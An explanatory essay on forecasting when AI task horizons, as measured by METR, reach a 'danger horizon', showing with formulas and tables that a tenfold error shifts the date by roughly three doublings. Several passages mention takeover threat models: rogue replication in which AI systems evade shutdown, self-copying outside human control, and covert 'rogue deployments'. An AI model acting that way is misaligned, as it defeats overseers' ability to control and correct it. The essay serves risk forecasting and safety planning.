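# How errors in the danger horizon affect the predicted date at which AI reaches it

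## Task horizons and the claim that a tenfold error costs about two years

The task horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and the horizon is the length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time, based on a statistical fit. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 under the name "time horizon". Its researchers found that the task horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months (the doubling time) since 2019.

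The danger horizon is the task horizon at which an AI system could cause severe harm through autonomous action. Such a horizon presumably exists, but nobody knows how long it is. If task horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, any estimate of the danger horizon implies a crossing date, the date at which the trend reaches it. If the best systems now stand at 20 hours and the best guess for the danger horizon is 2,000 hours, about a work-year, the true figure could still be 200 hours or 20,000. A tenfold error like this would shift the crossing date by only around two years, by METR's estimate, because under exponential growth it amounts to a few doublings.

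### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A few tasks run to about 30 hours.

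METR then timed people doing the tasks. The testers had about five years of relevant experience on average. According to the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), testers on the largest group of tasks worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, had their screens recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow tester. For 21 tasks without a usable time, the researchers estimated one.

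Next, each AI system attempts every task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts, which METR reduces to pass or fail. Success falls as tasks get longer. In early 2025 the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks above about four hours. To get a single number out of that decline, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each model's results:

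p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The values of h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters. If the curve gives a model with a one-hour horizon a 70% success rate on half-hour tasks, it must give the model 30% on two-hour tasks.

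A fit this rigid can produce odd readings. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes even though the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed all six samples between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

Using the logarithm also assumes that a tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty wherever it occurs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to be nonlinear. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. I would call this a mild problem for a forecast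 that starts at 20 hours, except that very few tasks of that length exist to check the linear part.

### What the number does not mean

A task horizon of 20 hours refers to tasks that take a human 20 hours. AI agents work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current measurements. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A 2,000-hour task is one connected piece of work, in which what the worker finds in March changes what has to happen in June.

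"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A task horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can take over. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, unlike most jobs. The testers also started without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. A task that takes a contractor 20 hours may therefore take a maintainer only two, so an AI system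 that can complete it may be matching just two hours of the maintainer's work.

Horizons also differ between fields. In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Comparing a danger horizon with a measured horizon is therefore meaningful only if both refer to the same kind of task.

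### From a steady doubling to a crossing date

On an ordinary chart, steady doubling makes a curve that starts out flat and ends up nearly vertical, because the gaps between 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours keep doubling too. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. If every doubling also takes the same time, the points lie on a straight line. METR's well-known chart uses a logarithmic scale. A straight line there already means exponential progress, as the newsletter Understanding AI reminded its readers, and a model above the line is ahead of that exponential trend.

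Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In the exponential trend that best fits the points, the horizon doubles every 207 days.

The crossing date is the date at which that line, extended into the future, reaches the danger horizon. In the example, the task horizon doubles from 20 hours to 40, 80, 160, 320, 640, 1,280 and then 2,560, so it passes 2,000 hours about two thirds of the way through the seventh doubling. Multiplying these roughly 6.6 doublings by the doubling time in months gives the number of months until the crossing date.

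Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, which they set at 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029. When they used only the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, they found about a 50% chance that AI would reach it by the end of 2027.

The line can also be used to predict the horizon on a given date, and one such forecast shows how much the prediction depends on the slope. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra started from the longest horizon recorded so far, about five hours, and a trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours in case the pace had picked up. By early March, METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She did not take that estimate literally, but concluded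 that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

### Why a long horizon is a warning sign

The harms that worry METR's researchers include an AI system developing biological or nuclear weapons by itself, or copying itself and adapting outside human control. Each would require a long chain of actions, with mistakes to notice and repair along the way. AI agents have tended to fail more at stringing actions together than at the single steps, and a longer task horizon is evidence that they are getting better at this.

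Nobody knows how long a task horizon an AI system needs to be dangerous. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, might be able to do catastrophic harm, but they did not name a threshold. They chose a month largely for economic reasons. A new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, and an AI system that could do month-long tasks might pick up the context of a job as an employee does.

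Longer task horizons are harder to define. In its note, METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI system replaces a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job unsupervised. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human that could settle which. A danger horizon of 2,000 hours has the same ambiguity, so it is easy to imagine a guess being off by a factor of ten in either direction.

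### METR's statement, and its extension to the danger horizon

The claim about tenfold errors first became prominent in METR's post announcing the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, METR wrote, "that only changes the arrival time by around 2 years". The change is this small because the task horizon doubles every seven months, so growing tenfold takes a little more than three doublings, or roughly two years.

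METR was referring to errors in measured horizons. If its tasks were so much tidier than real work that every published horizon was ten times too long, the true trend line would run below and parallel to the published one, and would reach any given horizon about two years later.

The lines are parallel only if the horizons of old and new models are off by about the same factor. Kwa and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the horizons of all models together. They therefore trusted the slope more than any single horizon. Later work mostly supports them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than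 10% in every variant. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if stronger testers took on the harder tasks, which could not be tested without more data from METR.

The same reasoning applies to an error in the danger horizon, which moves the horizontal line instead of the trend. Suppose the best systems are at 20 hours but the danger horizon is 20,000 hours, ten times the best guess of 2,000. The trend then has to grow a thousandfold to reach it. The trend also has to grow a thousandfold if the danger horizon is 2,000 hours but METR's figure is ten times too high and the best systems are at 2 hours. Both errors add the same number of doublings and delay the crossing date equally, because the two horizons affect the date only through their ratio.

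The extended claim is stronger than METR's own in one respect, because a wrong guess about the danger horizon cannot change the slope of the trend line. It is weaker in another, because no set of tasks would reveal the danger horizon, whereas METR can reduce measurement error by timing more people and writing more tasks. People may learn the danger horizon's value only after a system has passed it.

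The two-year figure also depends on the doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, which was about seven months over 2019 to 2025. The recent pace is faster. When METR updated its chart in November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time on the earlier version as four months. At that pace, a tenfold error moves the crossing date by a little over a year.

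## Why a tenfold error is worth about three doublings

If the task horizon doubles at a steady pace, the crossing date depends on the current horizon h, the danger horizon H and the doubling time D. After t months the task horizon has doubled t/D times, so it has grown from h to

h × 2^(t/D)

Let T be the waiting time, the number of months until the crossing date. At that point the task horizon equals the danger horizon:

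h × 2^(T/D) = H

Dividing both sides by h gives 2^(T/D) = H/h. By definition, the exponent that turns 2 into H/h is the base-2 logarithm of H/h, so T/D = log₂(H/h). This is the distance in doublings. Multiplying it by the length of one doubling gives the waiting time:

T = D × log₂(H/h)

Now suppose the true danger horizon is f times the guess. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the true waiting time is

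D × log₂(f × H/h) = D × log₂(H/h) + D × log₂(f)

The first term on the right is the original forecast, and the second is the correction for the error. Neither H nor h appears in the second term, so someone who guesses 50 hours when the truth is 500 gets the date wrong by as many months as someone who guesses 5,000 when the truth is 50,000, although the first guess is off by 450 hours and the second by 45,000. If the guess is too high by a factor of f rather than too low, the true date is earlier than the forecast by the same number of months.

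For a tenfold error, f is 10. Three doublings multiply a number by 8 and four multiply it by 16, so multiplying it by 10 takes about 3.32 doublings. How many months that takes depends on the doubling time, D. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months, and 131 days since 2023, which is a little over four months.

| Error factor | Doublings | Shift if D is 4 months | Shift if D is 7 months |
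|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 | 1.58 | 6.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 10 | 3.32 | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |
| 100 | 6.64 | 26.6 months | 46.5 months |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 39.9 months | 69.8 months |

With the unrounded doubling times, a tenfold error costs 14.3 or 21.4 months, so the rounding makes a difference of a month or two.

A hundredfold error shifts the predicted date only twice as far as a tenfold one, because 100 is 10 × 10 and the logarithms add. Separate errors combine the same way. If the danger horizon is ten times longer than the guess and the current horizon is three times shorter than the published figure, the factors multiply to 30 and the shifts add to 19.6 months (13.3 + 6.3) at the faster pace. If the current horizon is instead three times longer than the published figure, the two errors partly cancel, and the shift falls to about 7 months.

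### The 2,000-hour example

If the current horizon is 20 hours and the danger horizon is 2,000 hours, H/h is 100 and the danger horizon is 6.64 doublings away. The trend reaches it in 26.6 months if the doubling time is four months, and in 46.5 months if it is seven.

If the danger horizon is really 200 hours, the ratio falls to 10 and the waiting time halves, to 13.3 months at the faster pace or 23.3 months at the slower one. If it is 20,000 hours, the ratio rises to 1,000 and the waiting time grows by half, to 39.9 or 69.8 months. The longest danger horizon in this range is a hundred times the shortest, but at either pace the latest date is only three times as far away as the earliest. The best guess at the slower pace is also later than the latest date at the faster pace, so an error in D can matter at least as much as a tenfold error in H.

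The formula nearly reproduces Kwa and colleagues' forecast for one-month tasks. Their working month is about 91 times the horizon of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. That is 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each. The resulting date is the end of 2028, about half a year before their central estimate. One reason for the gap is that o3 was above the trend line, and they extended the line instead of starting from the best model. A forecast from a trend should use the trend's value today for h, which can be lower than the latest record.

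### What "insensitive" means

The crossing date is not very sensitive to small errors in the danger horizon. At a danger horizon of 2,000 hours and a four-month doubling time, adding one hour to the horizon delays the crossing by about two hours. An error of 1% moves the date by two or three days, whether the danger horizon is 200 hours or 20,000.

A tenfold error is large compared with the forecast itself, though. In the example, it shifts the date by 13.3 months out of 26.6, or 23.3 out of 46.5, half the waiting time in both cases. The share is smaller when the danger horizon is further from the current horizon. A tenfold error equals the whole waiting time if the danger horizon is ten times the current horizon, but only a third of it if the danger horizon is a thousand times the current horizon.

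When the danger horizon is less than about 2.7 times the current horizon, a small percentage error in it changes the predicted wait by a larger percentage. For example, if the danger horizon is estimated at 40 hours, one doubling away, but is actually 44 hours, it is 10% longer than estimated and the wait is 14% longer.

Predicting the date at which AI reaches the danger horizon to within six months either way requires knowing the horizon to within a factor of 2.8 if the doubling time is four months, and 1.8 if it is seven. For an accuracy of one year either way, the factors are 8 and 3.3. The same error in the danger horizon therefore shifts the predicted date less when progress is faster.

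### When the low end has already passed

T can also be negative. If the best systems have a horizon of 20 hours and the danger horizon is 10 hours, then H/h is one half, its base-2 logarithm is −1, and the trend crossed the danger horizon one doubling ago.

If the danger horizon is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, AI may already have reached it whenever the best guess is less than ten times the current horizon. For example, if the best guess is 100 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. With a four-month doubling time, the central forecast is that AI will reach the danger horizon in 9.3 months, but the range runs from four months ago to 22.6 months from now. With a seven-month doubling time, it runs from seven months ago to 39.5 months from now. For a given doubling time, a tenfold error moves the date by the same number of months whatever the best guess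 is.

The trend alone therefore can't show whether AI has already reached the danger horizon. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't settle it either, because the danger horizon marks what a system is able to do, and a system may have an ability for some time before it leads to a catastrophe. The current horizon is also hard to measure at these lengths. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

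The best guess of 2,000 hours avoids this problem for now, since its low end of 200 hours is still ten times the current horizon. At the faster pace, the best systems will reach 200 hours in 13.3 months. If nobody has narrowed the range by then, the earliest predicted date will have passed in this case too.

### How linear growth would differ

Logarithms appear in the formula only because growth is exponential. If the task horizon instead grew by a fixed number of hours each month, a, the waiting time would be

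T = (H − h)/a

If growth were linear and still reached 2,000 hours in 26.6 months, it would add about 74 hours a month. Reaching a danger horizon of 20,000 hours would then take 268 months, or more than 22 years, which is roughly ten times as long. Under exponential growth, it would take 39.9 months.

Under linear growth, a danger horizon of 200 hours would be less than two and a half months away, compared with 13.3 months under exponential growth. A doubling trend adds most of its hours near the end, so it takes longer to reach short horizons. With linear growth, a tenfold uncertainty would leave a range from ten weeks to 22 years, and a predicted date would be of little use without a good estimate of the danger horizon.

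METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. This does not guarantee that growth will continue to be exponential.

### Earlier uses of the same arithmetic

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Albert Bartlett described a friend who was sure that the United States still had as much undiscovered oil as it had ever used. Since the country had been using oil for about 120 years, the friend expected the undiscovered oil to last another 120. Bartlett answered that it would last one doubling time of consumption, or about a decade.

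His formula gives the time until a resource runs out if consumption keeps growing at a fixed rate. Let r₀ be current consumption per year, k the growth rate and R the amount left. Adding up consumption from now until time T gives a total of (r₀/k) × (e^(kT) − 1). Setting that total equal to R and solving for T gives what Bartlett called the exponential expiration time:

T = (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1)

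The "+ 1" appears because the threshold here applies to a running total, whereas a danger horizon applies to the growing quantity itself. When the resource is large compared with yearly use, the "+ 1" hardly matters, and a tenfold error in R adds ln(10)/k years. The doubling time is ln(2)/k, so this is again 3.32 doublings. For smaller resources, the error adds slightly less.

For world oil, Bartlett used an estimate of 1,691 billion barrels remaining and 1970 production of 16.7 billion barrels a year. The oil would last 101 years at constant production and 29.8 years if production grew 7% a year. Ten times as much oil would last about 1,010 years at constant production but only 61 years with the same growth. Bartlett also calculated an absurd upper limit by treating the whole volume of the Earth as oil. That much oil would last 410 billion years at the 1970 rate, but only 342 years if production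 kept growing at its historical 7.04% a year.

Bartlett concluded that, under exponential growth, we can reliably estimate how long a resource will last without an accurate estimate of its size. We do need a good estimate of the growth rate. In his table, the 1,691 billion barrels last 29.8 years at 7% growth and 69.9 years at 1%.

Pollanen (2025) gives a more recent example in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, which considers mass surveillance systems that flag anyone who matches a set number of suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made. As the amount of data grows, innocent people match more attributes by chance, and false alerts become practically certain around when the expected number of chance matches reaches the threshold. If the data double every year, doubling the threshold keeps the system usable for one more year, and raising it tenfold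 keeps it usable for 3.3 more years. At 50% growth a year, starting from one expected chance match, raising the threshold from 3 to 10 extends the system's life from 2.7 to 5.7 years. Pollanen notes that if the data grew linearly, the system's life would rise linearly with the threshold.

The same calculation applies to forecasts of when computers could simulate a human brain, where the uncertainty is far greater than tenfold. The simulation might need around 10¹⁸ operations per second if it is enough to model the firing of individual neurons, 10²² if it must model the electrical activity inside each neuron, and 10⁴³ if it must follow single molecules. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, needing the second level of detail instead of the first delays the date by only about 15 years, even though it takes ten thousand times as much computing power.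 Needing the third level takes 10²⁵ times as much computing power as the first and delays the date by more than 90 years.

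## From a range of danger horizons to a range of dates

The best guess of 2,000 hours is only an illustration, and published guesses are both higher and lower. Most give the task horizon at which AI could automate AI research, or at least the coding, rather than the horizon at which AI becomes dangerous. METR describes two precursors to an AI takeover. One is the automation of AI research, by systems that make researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of humans and evade attempts to shut them down.

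### Six published values

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected how far OpenAI's models might advance over the following six months. Its worst case was a time horizon of about 13 hours, and it believed most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20. METR judged that even 20 hours was too short for catastrophic risk through either precursor, so 20 hours is a lower bound on the danger horizon, which could be far higher. Kwa and colleagues said only that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI that can complete month-long projects, so one month isn't a best guess either.

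The other values are about coding and research. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated what horizon a "superhuman coder" would need. They defined this as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half and Lifland's was ten years, both in working time.

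Daniel Kokotajlo is a member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he similarly guessed that an "Automated Coder" would require a one-year horizon. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, suggests that six-month horizons would probably let AI companies speed up their internal research about twofold. The post doesn't specify a success rate, but it extends METR's 50% trend.

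Lifland, Jurkovic and Kokotajlo all required an 80% success rate, which is stricter than 50%. Multiplying their figures by four gives a rough equivalent at 50%, because METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Proposer | Date | Horizon | Success rate | Equivalent at 50% | Doublings above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (lower bound) | November 2025 | 20 hours | 50% | 20 hours | 0 |
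| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | 1 month (167 hours) | 50% | 167 hours | 3.1 |
| Jurkovic, in Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | 1.5 months (250 hours) | 80% | 1,000 hours | 5.6 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | 6 months (1,000 hours) | 50% | 1,000 hours | 5.6 |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | 1 year (2,000 hours) | 80% | 8,000 hours | 8.6 |
| Lifland, in Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 80% | 80,000 hours | 12.0 |

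The highest danger horizon is 4,000 times the lowest. The trend would take four years to go from the lowest to the highest if it doubled every four months, and seven years if it doubled every seven. Some of this spread comes from differences between the milestones, but Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates for the same milestone, in the same document, differed by a factor of 80. That difference alone shifts the predicted date by 25 months at the four-month doubling time and by 44 months at the seven-month doubling time.

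Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of tasks. Lifland's ten-year requirement is for tasks like METR's, with human times measured the way METR measures them. In the same forecast, the requirement for real work, timed with the best people under strong incentives, is six months, which is 20 times shorter, or more than four doublings.

Each forecaster was also very unsure of his own estimate. Jurkovic gave an 80% chance that the required horizon lay between 16 and 4,000 hours, a range of eight doublings. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years, almost 14 doublings. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need a 100-year horizon. He estimated three years at the time and cut this to one year about three months later. With a four-month doubling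 time, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by 6.3 months.

### Converting the distribution

A forecaster this unsure can turn a range of danger horizons into chances for particular dates. The chance that AI has crossed the danger horizon by a given month is the chance that the danger horizon is no longer than the task horizon the trend has reached by then. In the example, at a four-month doubling time, the best systems go from 20 hours to 160 hours in a year, so the chance that AI crosses within 12 months is the chance that the danger horizon is 160 hours or less. This works for any set of beliefs about the danger horizon, including a curve drawn by hand.

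The conversion is especially simple if the beliefs form a bell curve, or normal distribution, on a logarithmic scale. The danger horizon then has what statisticians call a lognormal distribution, the shape that Lifland and Jurkovic used. A danger horizon ten times too short is then as likely as one ten times too long. Every factor of ten in the danger horizon moves the crossing date by the same number of months, so the bell curve keeps its shape when the horizontal axis changes from the logarithm of hours to months. If M is the median danger horizon and s is the standard deviation measured in factors of ten, the waiting time has a normal distribution with

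mean = D × log₂(M/h)

standard deviation = D × log₂(10) × s ≈ 3.32 × D × s

As before, D is the doubling time and h the current horizon.

Suppose the median is 2,000 hours and the standard deviation is one factor of ten. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the danger horizon is between 200 and 20,000 hours, so the median could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. Jurkovic was about this uncertain. His 80% range implies a standard deviation of 0.94 factors of ten, while Lifland's implies 1.6. The five values in the table that are above METR's lower bound have a geometric mean of about 2,500 hours and a standard deviation of about one factor of ten. They are for different milestones and some come from people who work together, so they aren't a survey, but they suggest that the example is not unusual.

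The mean waiting time is still 26.6 months at the faster pace and 46.5 at the slower one, with standard deviations of 13.3 and 23.3 months. The chance of having crossed grows as follows:

| Months from now | Task horizon if D is 4 months | Chance of having crossed | Task horizon if D is 7 months | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 2% | 20 hours | 2% |
| 12 | 160 hours | 14% | 66 hours | 7% |
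| 24 | 1,280 hours | 42% | 215 hours | 17% |
| 36 | 10,240 hours | 76% | 707 hours | 33% |
| 48 | 81,920 hours | 95% | 2,319 hours | 53% |

The 2% in the top row is the chance that AI has already reached the danger horizon. It is the same for both doubling times because it depends only on whether the danger horizon is below 20 hours. Each pair of columns is calculated as if its doubling time were certain, so someone unsure of the doubling time should have a wider spread of dates than either pair shows.

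Averaging the possible danger horizons in hours and then looking up the date gives a misleadingly late date, because a few enormous values dominate the average. In the example, the average is about 28,000 hours, 14 times the median. At the faster pace, the trend reaches the average after 42 months and the median after 26.6. The same problem arises when combining guesses from several people. Averaging the logarithms, which gives the geometric mean, avoids it.

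### Why the early tail can matter more than the median

Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build. At the faster pace, the chance that AI crosses the danger horizon before the safeguard is ready is 14% if work starts today and 42% if it starts in a year. A planner who looks only at the median crossing date, which is more than two years off, might wait the year and still expect to finish in time. Waiting adds 28 percentage points of risk at the faster pace and 10 at the slower one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the safeguard costs and how bad the harm would be. For a severe harm, even the 10 points could justify substantial early spending.

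Greater uncertainty about the danger horizon makes both very early and very late crossings more likely. If the median stays at 2,000 hours but the standard deviation is 1.6 factors of ten, as wide as Lifland's, the chance of crossing within 12 months rises from 14% to 25% at the faster pace, and the chance that AI has already crossed rises from 2% to 11%. Someone who thinks nobody knows how long the danger horizon is therefore has more reason to prepare for an early crossing, unless they also think the median is too low.

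The published beliefs of Lifland and Jurkovic show the same thing. If the current 50% horizon is 20 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5 hours. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it will take four years to reach Lifland's median requirement, which is a horizon of ten years. But his full distribution gives a 5% chance of reaching the requirement within 12 months and a 13% chance within 24. Jurkovic's gives 20% and 54%. Lifland and Jurkovic did not forecast these dates themselves, because both thought growth might well speed up.

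### What a better estimate of the threshold would buy

If research reduced the uncertainty about the danger horizon from a factor of ten to a factor of three, the standard deviation of the crossing date would fall from 13.3 months to 6.3 at the faster pace, and from 23.3 to 11.1 at the slower one. It falls by about half because three is close to the square root of ten. Halving it again would require knowing the danger horizon to within a factor of 1.7, which seems difficult when METR can hardly measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

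A better estimate of the danger horizon could raise or lower the chance of an early crossing. At the faster pace, the chance of crossing within 12 months would fall from 14% to 1% if the estimate stayed at 2,000 hours, but rise to 42% if it came out at 200 hours. Planners would act very differently in these two cases, and for now they have to prepare for both.

Raising the lower bound can also help, and may be easier than finding the danger horizon. In the example, only 2% of the belief lies below METR's bound of 20 hours, so accepting that bound lowers the 12-month chance at the faster pace only from 14% to 12%. If METR could show that a system with a 100-hour horizon could not cause severe harm, that chance would fall to 4%. The 24-month chance would fall only from 42% to 36%, so a bound like this mostly increases confidence about the near future.

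### If there is no single danger horizon

There may be no single task length at which AI becomes dangerous. METR's two precursors need different skills, so they may arrive at different times. Each can also arrive in degrees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge. Such a deployment would fall far short of a takeover but would not be harmless.

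Automation also seems to rise gradually. METR pointed out in its January 2026 note that doubling the task horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI system may need human help half as often, but its failures are then likely to be more complex, and each will take people longer to fix. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) accordingly models the automated share of AI research as rising smoothly without ever reaching 100%.

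Different kinds of harm may become possible at different horizons, which is a good reason not to announce a single crossing date. The conversion from horizon to date still works, since it applies to each threshold separately. Suppose one kind of harm becomes possible at 500 hours, another at 2,000 and a third at 8,000. With a four-month doubling time, the trend reaches these thresholds after 18.6, 26.6 and 34.6 months. With a seven-month doubling time, it reaches them after 32.5, 46.5 and 60.5 months.

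If risk instead rises smoothly, the result is a period rather than a single date. For example, if a tenth of the eventual risk is present at a horizon of 200 hours and nine tenths at 20,000 hours, the trend takes 26.6 months to pass from one to the other at the faster pace and 46.5 months at the slower one. This period looks much like the earlier spread of beliefs about a sharp threshold, but research can narrow that spread because it comes from ignorance. If the risk really does build up over two years, better research will only describe the build-up more accurately, and the danger will not begin on a single date.

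Thresholds can also differ because harms require different skills or different reliability. Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both had the same threshold and a four-month doubling time, a harm that depended on using a computer by sight would arrive 21 to 27 months later than one that depended on software. An AI system hiding from the police might need to succeed far more than half the time. If the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, the logistic curve implies that the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter, so requiring 99% reliability would delay the crossing by 6.6 doublings. This figure is very rough. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, far more than it has.

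Converting horizons to dates is harder if no finite horizon is the right one. The AI Futures Project raised this possibility for the Automated Coder in its second update of 2026, and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It considers the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder much less uncertain than the horizon. Its two central figures for that uplift, 20-fold and 32-fold, are about three and a half months apart if uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were relying mainly on METR's estimate of how much AI already accelerates AI progress in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

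Someone who still prefers task horizons can give some weight to the possibility that no finite horizon is enough. Under steady doubling, the trend never reaches an infinite horizon, so that weight lowers the chance of crossing by the same proportion, whatever the date. A 20% weight lowers the chance of crossing within 12 months from 14% to 11%, and within 24 months from 42% to 34%.

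## Errors in measuring the current horizon

METR's figure for the current horizon is also an estimate. If it is too high by a factor of m, AI reaches the danger horizon D × log₂(m) later than predicted, just as it does when the danger horizon is m times longer than the guess. If the figure is too low by a factor of m, AI reaches the danger horizon earlier by the same amount.

The formula uses one doubling time, D, for both the published and the true trend. That is right only if METR overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, which makes the mistake a level error. In a slope error, the factor changes over time. Suppose the overstatement doubles every G months. The published horizon gains 1/D doublings a month, but the true horizon gains only

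1/D′ = 1/D − 1/G

where D′ is the true doubling time. If published horizons double every four months and the overstatement doubles once a year, the true doubling time is six months. The wait for 2,000 hours then grows from 26.6 months to 39.9, even if today's figure of 20 hours is correct. For a danger horizon of 20,000 hours, it grows from 39.9 months to 59.8. A slope error costs more the further away the danger horizon is, while a level error costs the same at any distance.

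METR trusts its estimate of the horizon's growth rate more than its estimates of individual models' horizons, because an unusually easy task suite would raise all the horizons together and so affect the growth rate less. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, about 19% either way, while the intervals for single models' horizons have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction.

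### Errors within METR's own tasks

People differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR had to guess a length instead of timing someone, 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis included this uncertainty in its horizon estimates. Random errors in the human times mostly cancel, so including them widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error can move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, if every human time is off in the same direction by as much as one tester typically differs from another. That is 1.2 doublings, or 4.8 months if horizons double every four months and 8.4 months if they double every seven.

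METR also leaves out failed human attempts. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%, which would bring the crossing date forward by 1.4 to 2.2 months at the faster pace. METR left the failures out because its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

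The shape of the fitted curve matters about as much. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which delays the crossing date by up to 2.5 or 4.4 months.

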